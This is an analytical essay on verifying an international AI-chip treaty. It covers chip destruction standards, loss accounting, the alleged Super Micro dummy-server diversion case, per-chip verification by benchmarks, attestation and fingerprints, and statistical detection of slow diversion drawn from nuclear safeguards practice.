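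A chip should count as destroyed only if the damage reaches the silicon itself, so a smashed board or a snapped connector shouldn't qualify. START I dealt with a similar problem by requiring owners to cut bombers and launchers at places that were "not an assembly joint", since parts separated at a joint can be rejoined there. The solder between a processor and its board is also an assembly joint, so a processor removed from a broken board could be soldered to another one.

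| Method | What is left | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shredding | Fragments | Large pieces survive, or the wrong chips go in |
| Removing the processor | A processor that may still work | Someone solders it to another board |
| Blowing a fuse or erasing a key | An intact chip | Someone finds a way around the lock |

Shredding is the safest of the three, but the treaty would have to specify a maximum size for the pieces. The silicon die in an H100 is nearly 3 cm across, so a coarse shredder could let one through whole. Fragments of a few millimetres would leave nothing to repair. The treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) is a model for this kind of rule, because its *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction* (1990) defines the destruction of a tank partly by measurable results. For example, a state that used a wrecking ball had to crack the hull in at least three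 places.

Removing the processor works only if the inspectorate keeps or destroys it. The advantage of this method is that the operator can keep the board and any data stored on it.

The third method uses features built into the chip to disable it. Manufacturers can include tiny fuses that, when blown, permanently stop the chip from starting, or an operator can erase the secret key the chip uses to prove its identity. Both are fast and cheap, but erasing the key may not stop the chip from computing, and neither works on a chip too damaged to respond. Inspectors would also have to trust that a state with a good laboratory couldn't undo the change. Disabling chips this way looks useful as a precaution while they await shredding, but less convincing as a replacement for shredding.

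### Waiting until chips are obsolete

Old chips stay useful for a long time, which is a problem for Baker's alternative of storing chips for a compulsory period before eliminating them. Nvidia launched the V100 in 2017, and the cluster of second-hand V100s described in *DumpsterCluster* still ran for a year. A V100 performs about an eighth as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100, so matching 80 H100s would take roughly 630 V100s, which a state could fit in an ordinary building.

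Companies retire chips like these because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. That efficiency would matter less to a state that can't get newer chips without declaring them. However, older chips make a large hidden site easier to notice because they use more power. Matching 10,000 H100s with V100s would take about 24 megawatts for the chips alone, compared with 7 megawatts for the H100s.

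Better algorithms make the problem worse. If every year they halve the computing power needed for a dangerous capability, an H100 taken out of storage after three years is eight times as useful for that purpose as when it went in. Storage would therefore suit only a treaty whose members mainly fear falling behind their rivals.

Storing retired chips for years would also create very large stockpiles. A state that had one million chips in use, retired 200,000 a year and had to keep each for ten years would end up with two million in warehouses, all of which would need guarding. Storing chips for a few months to collect a batch for destruction seems sensible, but storing them for ten years would mostly postpone disposal while the stockpile grew.

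### Making losses count

Some losses will remain unproven however carefully inspectors look. Accounting rules can make a false claim less rewarding in those cases.

If the treaty limits how many chips each state may own, it could continue to count lost chips toward that limit. Suppose a state owns its full quota of one million chips, hides 10,000 of them and reports them stolen. If the treaty lets the state replace them, it ends up with 1,010,000 chips. If the missing chips still count, the state has 990,000 declared chips and 10,000 hidden ones, so its total remains one million.

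The state has still gained 10,000 unmonitored chips. If it wants to run a prohibited training job, it might willingly give up 1% of its legal computing power for them. The treaty could double or triple that loss by counting each lost chip as two or three, but a determined state might accept that too. The rule works well against states that want more chips than the treaty allows, but much less well against states that want to use some in secret.

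Another rule would cap the losses a state can write off. The CFE protocol did this for the tanks, aircraft and other weapons that states had agreed to get rid of. A state could count accidental destruction towards its required reductions, but only up to 1.5% of its declared maximum holdings in each category. It had to tell the other members within seven days what had been destroyed, when, roughly where and how, and send documentary evidence within 90 days. If the facts were unclear, the reduction wasn't complete until the members had settled the matter.

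The deadlines would suit chips well, but 1.5% is too generous. For a state with a million chips, it comes to 15,000, more than a significant quantity of 10,000. A better cap would be a fraction of the significant quantity, perhaps half, applied to the total over many years. An annual cap of 5,000 would let a state hide a full significant quantity in two years. Losses above the cap would stay on the state's account until it recovered the chips or proved they had been destroyed.

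Both rules would punish honest victims. A company that loses $38 million of hardware to a gang would also lose the right to replace it. It might therefore not report the theft, and the inspectorate would lose its best chance of tracing the chips. A whole country could also reach the cap through theft. If all the equipment stolen in the United States had been H100s, thieves there would take 10,000 in about 16 months at the 2026 pace.

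The objection is stronger when the penalty falls on the company than when it falls on the state. A government could spread the lost quota across all its operators, so that each gave up little, and it would have a reason to pay for better guards. The inspectorate could also treat promptly reported losses more leniently than losses it discovers itself, which would make hiding a theft riskier than admitting it. Some unfairness would remain, especially for small states, where one stolen truckload could use up the whole allowance. But counting the chips as lost does not require the inspectorate to accuse anyone, and replacing them would increase the total number of chips in the world.

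## Dummy hardware in place of real chips

If a state replaces diverted chips with dummy hardware, the count still matches the register. The state doesn't have to falsely report chips as broken, stolen or destroyed, so it has no suspicious failure rate or theft to explain. American prosecutors say a smuggling ring fooled auditors in much this way in 2025.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three men connected with Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice president; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer". The main official account is a U.S. Department of Justice press release, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S.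 Artificial Intelligence Technology*, which summarises the indictment and describes every fact in it as an allegation.

In the alleged scheme, Liaw and Chang directed an unnamed company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro shipped the servers to Taiwan, often from the United States, and then on to the buyer. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China without the required American export licence. According to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, the indictment names Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips.

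The buyer spent about $2.5 billion in 2024 and 2025. *Supermicro’s co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China* (Gerut, 2026) reports that it became one of Super Micro's 15 largest customers. Prosecutors say servers worth at least $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, but the press release gives no total for the whole period.

If four-fifths of that $510 million paid for chips at the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, the ring moved the equivalent of about 13,000 H100s in roughly three weeks, more than the 10,000 that make up a significant quantity. At eight chips per server, that is about 1,600 servers. An FBI official quoted in a parallel release, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, mentions only "hundreds of servers", so the number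 is uncertain.

Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious and, as the orders grew, put holds on shipments and started audits. According to Nonpro Archive's summary of the indictment, Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds, Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and false leases made it look as if the buyer had enough data center space for its purchases.

For an audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled a rented warehouse with thousands of dummy servers, non-working replicas of the real ones. They brought in a team to set them up, according to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro launches internal probe after cofounder’s arrest*. The auditor apparently never saw the servers in person. TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War* reports that Sun sent photos and videos while the auditor enjoyed entertainment elsewhere at the buyer's expense.

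The Commerce Department's export-control bureau later told Super Micro that the buyer was diverting its orders. TechRadar says a second audit also involved dummies and ended with the bureau putting a hold on the buyer's shipments.

Before the Commerce Department did its own check in December 2025, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked some of the same dummies, used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked the dummies in Super Micro's boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed them, and the U.S. Department of Justice published some of the images. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun is also accused of making false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection.

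Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to obstruct justice. His sentencing is due in September 2027, according to Constantin (2026) in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). His trial was delayed and is now due in March 2027. His lawyer expected the company's response to a grand jury subpoena to include documents that could matter to the defence, according to Rubenfeld (2026) in *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*. Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders knew nothing of the scheme.

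Sun has admitted taking part in a conspiracy, but news reports of his plea don't list the specific acts he admitted. Nobody has proved anything against the other two. The dummy servers and the moved labels therefore remain allegations, though photographs and camera footage support them.

### What each check tested

The compliance staff checked whether the buyer's documents agreed with one another. They were right to ask for leases, because thousands of servers need a site with power. But the same people could forge both the leases and the orders, so an auditor would have needed to visit the leased building or contact its owner.

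The photos and videos from August were even weaker evidence. They showed that somebody had objects that looked like labelled servers, but not where the objects were or whether the same ones appeared in several pictures. A live video call in which the auditor chose which boxes to see would have been better, and a visit would have been better still.

In December an official inspected the supposedly stored servers. The press releases don't describe how the official examined them or how convincing the dummies were, but moving serial-number stickers would fool only someone who compared the stickers with a list. Trying to start a single dummy would have exposed it within minutes.

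The servers were supposed to be in storage, so the buyer had an innocent reason for not switching any of them on. Nvidia faced a similar difficulty with Megaspeed's unopened boxes. A treaty could treat boxed servers as unverified and require every declared warehouse to have a test bench with enough power and cooling to run a few servers at a time. If a bench held four servers and each test took 15 minutes, inspectors could test 128 servers in an eight-hour day.

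The cameras were the only check that recorded the preparation rather than the finished display. It isn't clear from the releases who owned the cameras or when investigators obtained the footage. An inspectorate would want to control its own cameras, since an operator who controls the recordings can get rid of them.

The most useful warning seems to have come from outside the audits. When the export-control bureau contacted Super Micro, it already believed that the buyer was diverting servers.

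### Four questions about one chip

An inspector looking at a chip might want to know four different things:

1. Does the label match the register?
2. Is the object a real AI chip?
3. Does it work as declared?
4. Is it the particular chip on the register?

The answers can differ, as four kinds of object that an inspector might find in a rack illustrate.

| Object in the rack | Label matches | Real AI chip | Works as declared | The listed chip |
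|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replica with a real chip's label | Yes | No | No | No |
| Listed chip that has died | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Older model with a newer chip's label | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Same model, borrowed from another site and relabelled | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Inspectors can't tell the four objects apart by checking labels, because all four pass. The dead chip isn't diversion, so inspectors should simply tell the operator to move it to the cage for broken chips.

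Inspectors have reason to check that each chip is the particular one declared, not just one of the same type. A chip borrowed from another declared site could be counted twice, a trick that nuclear inspectors guard against with fuel assemblies. An undeclared chip in a declared rack would also be valuable evidence that the opening declaration was incomplete, even though swapping a declared H100 for an identical undeclared one leaves the number of hidden H100s unchanged.

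### Labels and a look inside

Reading labels is the easiest check. It catches clerical mistakes, missing units and serial numbers that appear at two sites, but not labels moved from real chips to dummies. Inspectors can make moving labels harder by attaching their own, designed to tear when peeled off, to the processor module as well as the box. A laboratory might still be able to copy these labels.

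An inspector can better judge whether a server is real by opening the chassis. In a typical H100 server, the inspector would expect eight large modules under metal heat sinks, and the boards and cables that connect them. An empty case would fail immediately. A replica would probably fail too, unless its makers had copied the inside as carefully as the outside, which costs much more per unit.

Inspectors who see eight modules still can't tell which chips they contain. The heat sink hides the processor, and removing it is slow and may damage the chip. The markings underneath may also be false, since counterfeiters have often re-marked old electronic components as newer ones. This visual check works best against crude dummies, like those in the Super Micro case.

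### Asking the chip what it is

When a server is running, software can read each chip's model, memory size and serial number, as reported by the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it. This takes seconds, and an inspector could check a whole data center over its network. The check would reveal a server with fewer chips than declared, or a board carrying another board's label.

The operator, however, controls the machine that passes on the answer, and could alter its software to report whatever is on the register. Altered firmware inside the chip could do the same. Sellers of counterfeit graphics cards already change firmware so that an old card reports the name of a newer model. Inspectors can reduce this risk by starting the server from their own drive and checking that the firmware carries the manufacturer's digital signature, but they would still be relying on a number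 that a device reports about itself.

### Making the chip do the work

A timed benchmark tests performance directly. The inspector gives the server a calculation, times it and checks the result. The inspector picks the numbers at random on the day, so the operator can't prepare the answer in advance.

Inspectors could test a chip by having it multiply large matrices (tables of numbers), which AI chips are built to do. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns takes about 2n<sup>3</sup> operations. For n = 20,000, that is 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations, which an H100 could do in 16 milliseconds at its peak speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. At that speed, 3,750 such multiplications would take a minute. In practice, an H100 would take somewhat longer, so inspectors would compare the tested chip's time with that of a chip they already trusted.

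The inspector doesn't need a second H100 to check the answers. In the 1970s the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a shortcut. If the chip reports that A × B = C, the inspector picks a random column r of zeros and ones and tests whether

A × (B × r) = C × r

Each side only requires multiplying matrices by a single column, which is far less work. If C is wrong, a test with one random column misses the error at most half the time, so ten tests all miss it less than once in 1,000 tries. For the matrices above, ten tests take about 2.4 × 10<sup>10</sup> operations, roughly 670 times fewer than the original multiplication, and an ordinary laptop can do them in seconds. The inspector would use whole numbers or allow for small rounding errors.

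A V100 labelled as an H100 would take about eight minutes to finish a job that takes a real H100 one minute. But the result depends on the task. Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker relative of the H100, for the Chinese market under American export rules. It does only about 15% as much 16-bit arithmetic per second as an H100, but its memory moves data about 20% faster, so it would score higher on a benchmark that mostly moved data. Inspectors should test arithmetic, memory size and memory speed separately.

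The correct answer might also come from a chip somewhere else, with the server in the rack only relaying messages. Timing alone can't rule this out. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so the round trip to a chip 100 km away adds only one millisecond to a one-minute test.

The best remedy is for inspectors to disconnect the server from every network except their own cable and measure the electricity it uses. An H100 can draw about 700 watts under full load, so eight can draw about 5.6 kilowatts. A server that returns correct answers while drawing only a few hundred watts isn't doing the calculation itself.

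A benchmark can't show which H100 ran it, so an operator could pass every time by borrowing working H100s from another site for the inspection.

### Attestation by a key inside the chip

Attestation is a way for a chip to prove its identity with a secret key. Nvidia built this feature into the H100. A simple version has four steps:

1. The manufacturer puts a different secret key inside each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
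2. The inspector sends the chip a new random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns the signature.
4. The inspector checks the signature with the public key and compares the certificate with the register.

Only a device with the secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can check it with the public key. Each challenge uses a new random number, so the operator can't replay an old answer. If the sticker on a board came from another chip, the signature won't match the listed identity. Inspectors could also challenge every chip at two sites at the same moment, so that a borrowed chip couldn't answer for the identities listed at both.

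The signature shows that something with the right key answered, but not that the answer came from the object in front of the inspector. An operator could relay the random number to the real chip in a hidden building. The remedy is again to isolate the server, which is a good reason to do attestation in person as well as over a network.

A more serious problem is that someone might extract the chip's attestation key, as researchers have already done in laboratories with Intel and AMD server processors. A device holding the stolen key could then answer for the missing chip. The real chip would never need to respond to anyone, so inspectors would not see two devices using the same key. The risk depends on how long each extraction takes. If a laboratory needed one day per chip, extracting keys from 10,000 chips within a year would take about 27 laboratories, and the work might damage some chips.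 A design flaw that let a state extract keys quickly would be far worse, and inspectors might not hear of it for years.

Inspectors should combine attestation with a benchmark. The inspector isolates the server, has every chip sign a random number, and then times a calculation while measuring the server's power draw. A device with a stolen key but little computing power would pass the signature test and fail the benchmark.

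Attestation doesn't work on dead chips or on some older chips, which lack a suitable key. It also requires trusting the manufacturer. If a company issued certificates for keys it had never put into chips, or kept copies of the secret keys, an inspector checking signatures couldn't tell.

### Physical fingerprints

A physical fingerprint depends on small accidental differences between objects rather than on a secret. No two chip packages have exactly the same surface texture under a microscope. Differences between transistors also make each chip respond slightly differently to the same electrical test. Inspectors would record the pattern once, then measure it again at later visits.

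Two readings of the same chip never agree perfectly, so inspectors need a rule for deciding whether two readings match. Suppose a fingerprint consists of 1,000 independent bits, two readings of one chip differ in about 5% of them, and readings of different chips differ in about half. Inspectors could accept a match when fewer than 250 bits differ. Readings would differ in about 50 bits for the same chip, with a standard deviation of 7, and about 500 for different chips, with a standard deviation of 16. Both averages are so far from 250 that chance mistakes would almost never happen. Real fingerprints would be messier because the bits wouldn't all be independent, and dirt, heat or wear could change the surface.

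Inspectors can also attach an identifying tag to each chip. Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, developed a tag for identifying missiles under arms control treaties. It consists of reflective crystals scattered through clear resin, and light from different angles produces a pattern that would be very hard to copy. On a chip, the tag would have to bond to the processor itself so that nobody could remove it intact, because an operator could move a tagged heat sink or lid to a dummy.

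A surface fingerprint's main advantage over attestation is that it still works when the chip is dead, so inspectors could use it on the broken chips that a state hands over. Stealing a key from the chip also doesn't help a cheat pass this check.

Physical fingerprints have two big drawbacks. The first is the labour. At five minutes per chip, recording a million would take about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for 42 people. Installed chips would take longer because of their heat sinks, but recording new chips at the factory would be much easier. The second is that a fingerprint shows that an object is the same one as before, not that it can compute. If a dummy is already in the rack when the inspectorate records its fingerprint, it will match at every later inspection. The first inspection therefore needs to include a benchmark.

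### Empty servers and half-empty ones

The IAEA's classes of defect fit servers quite well if a server is treated as the listed item and its computing power as the material inside. An empty chassis or a replica is a gross defect. A server with some of its chips missing, or with weaker chips in their place, is a partial defect.

| What inspectors find in place of a server with eight H100s | Computing power missing | Time for a one-minute benchmark |
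|---|---|---|
| Empty chassis or replica | 100% | Never finishes |
| Eight H20s | 85% | 6 min 40 s |
| Six H100s | 25% | 80 s |
| Seven H100s | 12.5% | 69 s |

The benchmark times are based on the assumption that the work divides evenly among the chips. If repeated runs on a healthy server vary by only 1 or 2%, even one missing chip should be obvious.

Partial defects are easier to find in servers than in plutonium stores. A state can skim 2% from each can of plutonium (a bias defect), but bias defects hardly arise in servers because part of an H100 is useless on its own. The least that anyone can usefully take from an eight-chip server is one chip, and a simple timed test is enough to detect that.

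Partial defects still matter because checks from the outside don't detect them. Suppose a site has 12,500 servers with eight chips each and the state wants to divert 10,000 chips. It could replace 1,250 whole servers with replicas, which is 10% of the site, or take two chips from each of 5,000 servers, which is 40%. An inspector picking servers at random would be four times as likely to pick an altered server in the second case. But the servers with missing chips would look right from the outside, carry genuine labels and start normally, so the inspector would have to open them, query every chip or run a benchmark to detect the missing chips.

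This is another reason, besides repairs, for the register to list every processor separately. Each missing chip then becomes a missing item.

### How a state differs from a smuggling ring

The men in the Super Micro case allegedly relied on replicas, stickers and a cooperative auditor. A state would have much better laboratories and might extract keys, alter firmware or produce convincing copies of a tamper-evident label. If it had its own chip industry, it could tell a manufacturer to issue false certificates.

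A state would also control the site and the services it depends on. Cameras recorded the smugglers, and the export-control bureau they had to deal with answered to another government. At a state-run data center, the guards, the network engineers and the electricity company might all help with the deception. Inspectors would need to bring their own power meters and cables, and to choose which servers to test after they arrived, so that the state had no time to prepare those servers.

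A state could also refuse access on grounds of national security without looking as guilty as a private buyer would. Its objection might be sincere, because inspectors who start a military server from their own drive could copy data or leave something behind. One compromise is to remove all the storage drives first, let the host country's engineers examine the inspectors' software in advance, and leave the test equipment at the site afterwards. Each server would have to stop its normal work for the test, but only for a quarter of an hour.

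China would have reason to doubt an American company's certificate that a key belongs to a real chip, and the United States would have the same doubt about a Chinese company's. The inspectorate could rely less on manufacturers by making its own record of each chip. It would test the chip in isolation, take its fingerprint and record its public key. The manufacturer might still have a copy of the secret key, but the key alone wouldn't reproduce the chip's fingerprint or perform its calculations.

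Attestation would probably be enough on its own against a smuggling ring, since few criminals can extract thousands of keys. But a rich country can copy a label, a serial number or a key onto a cheap object, so inspectors dealing with a state should rely more on checks that don't depend on keeping a secret. One such check is a timed benchmark on an isolated server. A cheap object can't do an H100's arithmetic, so to pass, the state would have to leave about as much computing power in the rack as it had taken out.

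## Small removals spread over months and years

A state that takes only a few chips at a time may not need dummy chips or false reports of breakage and theft, because each small gap in the inventory could pass for a clerical error.

Nuclear inspectors call this protracted diversion, which the IAEA defines as a series of small diversions that add up to a significant quantity over one balance period, the time between two stocktakings. In an abrupt diversion, the state takes a significant quantity, or a large share of a smaller stock, at once. Inspectors can catch an abrupt diversion by visiting between stocktakings, but they have to examine the accounts over time to catch a protracted one.

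### One month at a time

Suppose a state has a million declared chips and inspectors close a balance every month. Even without cheating, the inventory difference will vary because of late paperwork, chips in transit and mistyped serial numbers. If its standard deviation is 300 chips and inspectors raise an alarm at three standard deviations, the alarm threshold is 900 chips.

The state now starts removing 500 chips a month. The average difference rises to 500, and the chance of an alarm in any one month is only 9%. After twelve months, however, 6,000 chips are missing. Random errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the twelve-month total is

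√12 × 300 ≈ 1,040

and 6,000 is nearly six standard deviations above zero, which honest errors would almost never produce. The missing chips grow in proportion to the number of months, but the random error grows only with its square root. By the fourth month the expected total is already more than three standard deviations above zero.

The monthly alarm is still of some use here, since a 9% chance of an alarm each month gives a 68% chance of at least one in the year. It does much worse against a more cautious state. The table compares it with a test of the yearly total, with the threshold set at about 2,230 chips so that both tests are equally likely to produce a false alarm when a state is honest.

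| Chips removed per month | Chance that at least one month exceeds 900 | Chance that the year's total exceeds 2,230 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 4% | 16% |
| 200 | 11% | 57% |
| 300 | 24% | 91% |
| 500 | 68% | over 99.9% |

The yearly total may be even more sensitive than this. *Dynamic Materials Accounting Systems* (Smith, Stirpe and Shipley, 1980) points out that an error in measuring the closing stock enters the next balance with the opposite sign, so it cancels out of the yearly total. Late paperwork has the same effect. If the record of 200 arriving chips is a month late, one month's books are off by 200 in one direction and the next month's by 200 in the other. If all the honest errors were like this, the spread of the yearly total would be about 300 instead of 1,040.

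### Page's test

A plain running sum is weak because nobody knows when a diversion will begin. Suppose the state complies for five years and then starts taking 500 chips a month. The sum already contains 60 months of random error, so the missing chips would take about 16 months to reach three standard deviations, instead of four.

The British statistician E. S. Page published a solution in 1954. His test, usually called CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), goes back to zero whenever the evidence points towards honesty. Yilmaz, Hou and colleagues (2015), in *Quickest Change Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles*, give the general form for nuclear diversion:

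W<sub>n</sub> = max(0, W<sub>n−1</sub> + log[f<sub>1</sub>(x<sub>n</sub>) / f<sub>0</sub>(x<sub>n</sub>)])

Here x<sub>n</sub> is the latest result, f<sub>1</sub> is how likely that result would be during a diversion, and f<sub>0</sub> is how likely it would be otherwise. Inspectors raise an alarm when W passes a fixed threshold. If both likelihoods are bell curves of the same width, centred on zero for an honest state and on r for a state that takes r chips a month, the formula simplifies (apart from a constant factor) to

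S<sub>n</sub> = max(0, S<sub>n−1</sub> + x<sub>n</sub> − r/2)

Each month the inspector adds the new inventory difference to a running total, subtracts half the removal rate r that the test is meant to catch, and replaces any negative result with zero. For r = 500, the inspector subtracts 250. In this invented example, the state starts removing chips in month 4 and the alarm threshold is 900.

| Month | Inventory difference | Plain running sum | Page's sum |
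|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −180 | −180 | 0 |
| 2 | 240 | 60 | 0 |
| 3 | −350 | −290 | 0 |
| 4 | 620 | 330 | 370 |
| 5 | 130 | 460 | 250 |
| 6 | 890 | 1,350 | 890 |
| 7 | 410 | 1,760 | 1,050 (alarm) |

No single month exceeds 900, and the plain sum of 1,760 is only 2.2 standard deviations above zero. Page's sum triggers an alarm in the fourth month of the diversion, which is typical. With these settings, it takes a little over four months on average to detect a state removing 500 chips a month, while the simple monthly alarm takes eleven. With either test, an honest state would face a false alarm about once in 60 years.

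Inspectors have to tune Page's test to a particular removal rate, and it can be slow to detect a lower one. A state that takes only 100 chips a month would go unnoticed for about ten years on average, and by then it would have 12,000. A second Page's test tuned to 100 a month, with the same false alarm rate, would catch it after about four years and 5,000 chips. Running both tests takes little extra effort, but it roughly doubles the number of false alarms.

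Testing every month may not be best. Avenhaus (1984), in *Decision Procedures for Material Balance Sequences*, says inspectors want both a high probability of detection and a short expected time to detection. These aims can conflict. Avenhaus and Jaech (1981), in *On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space*, found that if a state can spread a fixed total loss over the year however it likes, inspectors get the best guaranteed chance of detecting it by ignoring the interim stocktakings and testing only the overall balance. But then they can't detect the loss until the year is over. Markin and Shipley (1982), in *Timely Detection of Materials Loss*, compared tests, including Page's, on both how long they take to detect a loss and how often they catch an abrupt one. A chip inspectorate could reasonably use Page's test each month and a test of the overall balance each year.

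### What simulations and a blind trial found

Smith and colleagues at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, illustrated the problem with ten simulated plutonium balances. The results in grams were 47, 2, −109, 76, 2, 40, 62, −20, 34 and 18, which add up to 152. With a standard deviation of 100 g for the sum and a 5% false alarm probability, the alarm threshold was 165 g, so there was no alarm, even though the simulation had removed 25 g from every balance, or 250 g in total. The test had an 80% chance of detecting a loss that size.

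They then tried a sequential test, which has two thresholds. A sum above the upper one raises an alarm, a sum below the lower one clears the operator, and a sum in between means waiting for more data. After ten balances the sum was still between the thresholds. After the twelfth it reached 271 g and triggered the alarm, by which point the true loss was 300 g. Inspectors who want to test every new sum need a method like this to keep false alarms down.

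These tests work best with near-real-time accountancy, which supplies many balances a year instead of one. In another simulation of theft, set at a reprocessing plant in Barnwell, South Carolina, Smith and colleagues closed a balance every eight hours while a thief took about 12 kg of plutonium in small, equal amounts over two weeks. Checking the balances one at a time never raised an alarm, but the running sum raised one within about a day. In *Investigations on Detection Sensitivity of the NRTA Method*, Gupta, Bicking and Koutsouvelis (1985) simulated plants of several sizes with the false alarm rate fixed at 5%. They found that frequent accounting could reduce both the detectable loss and the time to detect it by a factor of 10 to 20 compared with annual balances, but only under some operating conditions.

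Staff at Barnwell also tried this with real equipment, using natural uranium in place of plutonium. According to Allied-General Nuclear Services, which built the plant, they made 22 abrupt removals and seven protracted ones during week-long runs in 1980 and 1981. The monitoring team knew about the removals in advance and could see nearly all of them in the data.

The last test was blind. The operators had to remove at least 8 kg during an 80-hour period, by any method and from any point. The monitors' running sum rose steadily to 16.4 kg. They subtracted an estimated 2.4 kg for uranium in the waste streams, compared flows around different pieces of equipment, and accused the operators of taking 8 to 14 kg from somewhere between the last purification column and the product tank. The operators admitted bleeding off 9.1 kg there.

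The result was impressive, but the monitors knew in advance that a removal would happen within a specific 80-hour period. The company didn't report how often the same analysis would have indicated a removal when there was none. Dayem, Hakkila and colleagues (1982), in *Materials Loss-Detection Sensitivities Using Process-Grade Measurements at AGNS BNFP*, did give error rates for data from the plant. With a 2.5% false alarm probability, they calculated a 50% chance of detecting a one-day loss of between 4 and 18 kg of uranium, depending on the part of the plant. A 95% chance would require a loss nearly twice as large.

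### Steady errors look like steady theft

At one stage of the blind test, uranium seemed to be disappearing at about 200 g an hour, but the operators were taking only about 100 g an hour. The rest came from a bias, or systematic error, in the instruments. The monitors could separate the two only because they had data from before the test, when the instruments already had the bias but nobody was taking uranium.

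Bias makes a running sum unreliable because it accumulates instead of canceling out. Suppose an error in the chip register adds 100 nonexistent chips to the books every month. An honest state would appear to have lost 1,200 chips after a year and 12,000 after ten. Inspectors could subtract 100 a month if they knew the size of the bias. But if they estimate it from the state's early records, they will also subtract any steady theft that was under way from the start, which is the same problem as with failure rates.

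If inspectors are unsure of the monthly bias by an amount b, the spread of the total after n months is given by

σ<sub>total</sub><sup>2</sup> = nσ<sup>2</sup> + (nb)<sup>2</sup>

With σ = 300 and b = 100, the smallest steady removal they could detect, at 95% detection and 5% false alarms, is:

| Length of record | Random errors only | With uncertain bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 285 chips a month | 435 chips a month |
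| 5 years | 127 | 353 |
| 10 years | 90 | 341 |

Without bias, inspectors could eventually detect any steady removal. Bias keeps the smallest rate they can detect at 329 chips a month or more, however long they wait, and at that rate a state would collect 10,000 chips in two and a half years. Testing more often or using a better formula doesn't lower this limit.

In a nuclear plant, the usual remedy is to recalibrate the instruments. In the Barnwell simulations by Smith and colleagues, better measurements and regular recalibration raised the chance of detecting a 10 kg loss after 24 balances from 25% to 90%.

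Missing chips are easier to trace than plutonium lost to a biased instrument, because each chip can be identified individually. As long as the chips have readable identifiers, which this method requires, an inspector can find out which 100 are missing this month. If they all turn out to be boards that one factory listed twice, correcting the register removes the bias. Honest discrepancies like this should clear up within a few months, while diverted chips stay missing. The inspectorate should therefore keep a list of every chip the state has failed to produce, with the date it was first missed.

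### Fifty sites that each look fine

A state can also spread its removals across many data centers. If the million chips are split equally among fifty sites with independent errors, a national monthly standard deviation of 300 corresponds to 300 ÷ √50, or about 42, at each site. The state can then take 500 chips a month by removing only ten from each.

| After twelve months | Chips missing | Standard deviation | Ratio |
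|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 120 | 147 | 0.8 |
| All fifty sites together | 6,000 | 1,040 | 5.8 |

Every site manager could truthfully report a result well within tolerance. The theft is obvious only to someone who adds up all fifty.

The national total also catches chips that disappear between sites. If one data center records sending 100 chips and the destination never records receiving them, each site's own books can still balance. The IAEA looks for such mismatches by comparing shipments with receipts, and sends states a statement of the results twice a year. Its rules also allow it to combine several balance areas at different sites into one for its own accounting. For a chip inspectorate to do the same, the sites would have to count their chips on the same date, which would also guard against one site borrowing another's chips for a count.

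Inspectors still need separate site balances, because a loss of 400 chips at one data center is more than nine standard deviations in that site's balance but only 1.3 in the national total. *Material Balance Areas and Frequencies For Large Reprocessing Plants* describes a similar trade-off in nuclear plants, where frequent balances over small areas each have little uncertainty but small repeated removals remain hard to detect. Testing at both levels produces more false alarms. Fifty sites, each tested monthly with a three-sigma threshold, would produce about 0.8 false alarms a year in total, even in an honest country. Adding sites together also doesn't remove a bias they share. If every site uses the same faulty software and overstates arrivals by two chips a month, the national error is 100 chips a month.

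### Is patience worth it to a cheater?

If a state removes chips slowly, the early ones become outdated while it collects the rest. The eightfold improvement from the V100 to the H100, launched five years later, works out at about 1.5 times a year. If that continued, a state that took 1,200 new chips every year would have 12,000 after ten years, but they would do only as much work as about 3,500 of the newest. Another ten years would hardly raise that figure, because the older chips would fall behind the newest about as fast as new ones were added. Training one model on several generations of chips is also awkward, since the slowest tend to hold up the rest.

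Each removal also risks exposure. Smith and colleagues argued that good accounting for plutonium forces a thief to steal in small amounts, and that each theft gives cameras or guards another chance to notice it. If every monthly removal had an independent 2% chance of exposure, a state that took 500 chips a month would face a 33% risk by the time it had 10,000. At 100 a month, the risk would be 87%. As staff changed over the years, more drivers, technicians and bookkeepers would know about the scheme, and any of them might talk.

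These figures probably exaggerate the danger to a state, because the risks of separate removals aren't really independent. A route that has worked twenty times will probably work again, and a state can choose the guards. As with retired chips in storage, ageing matters mainly to a state that wants to keep up with its rivals. A state that wants to cross a fixed training limit can still use old chips, because they do as many operations as they did when new.

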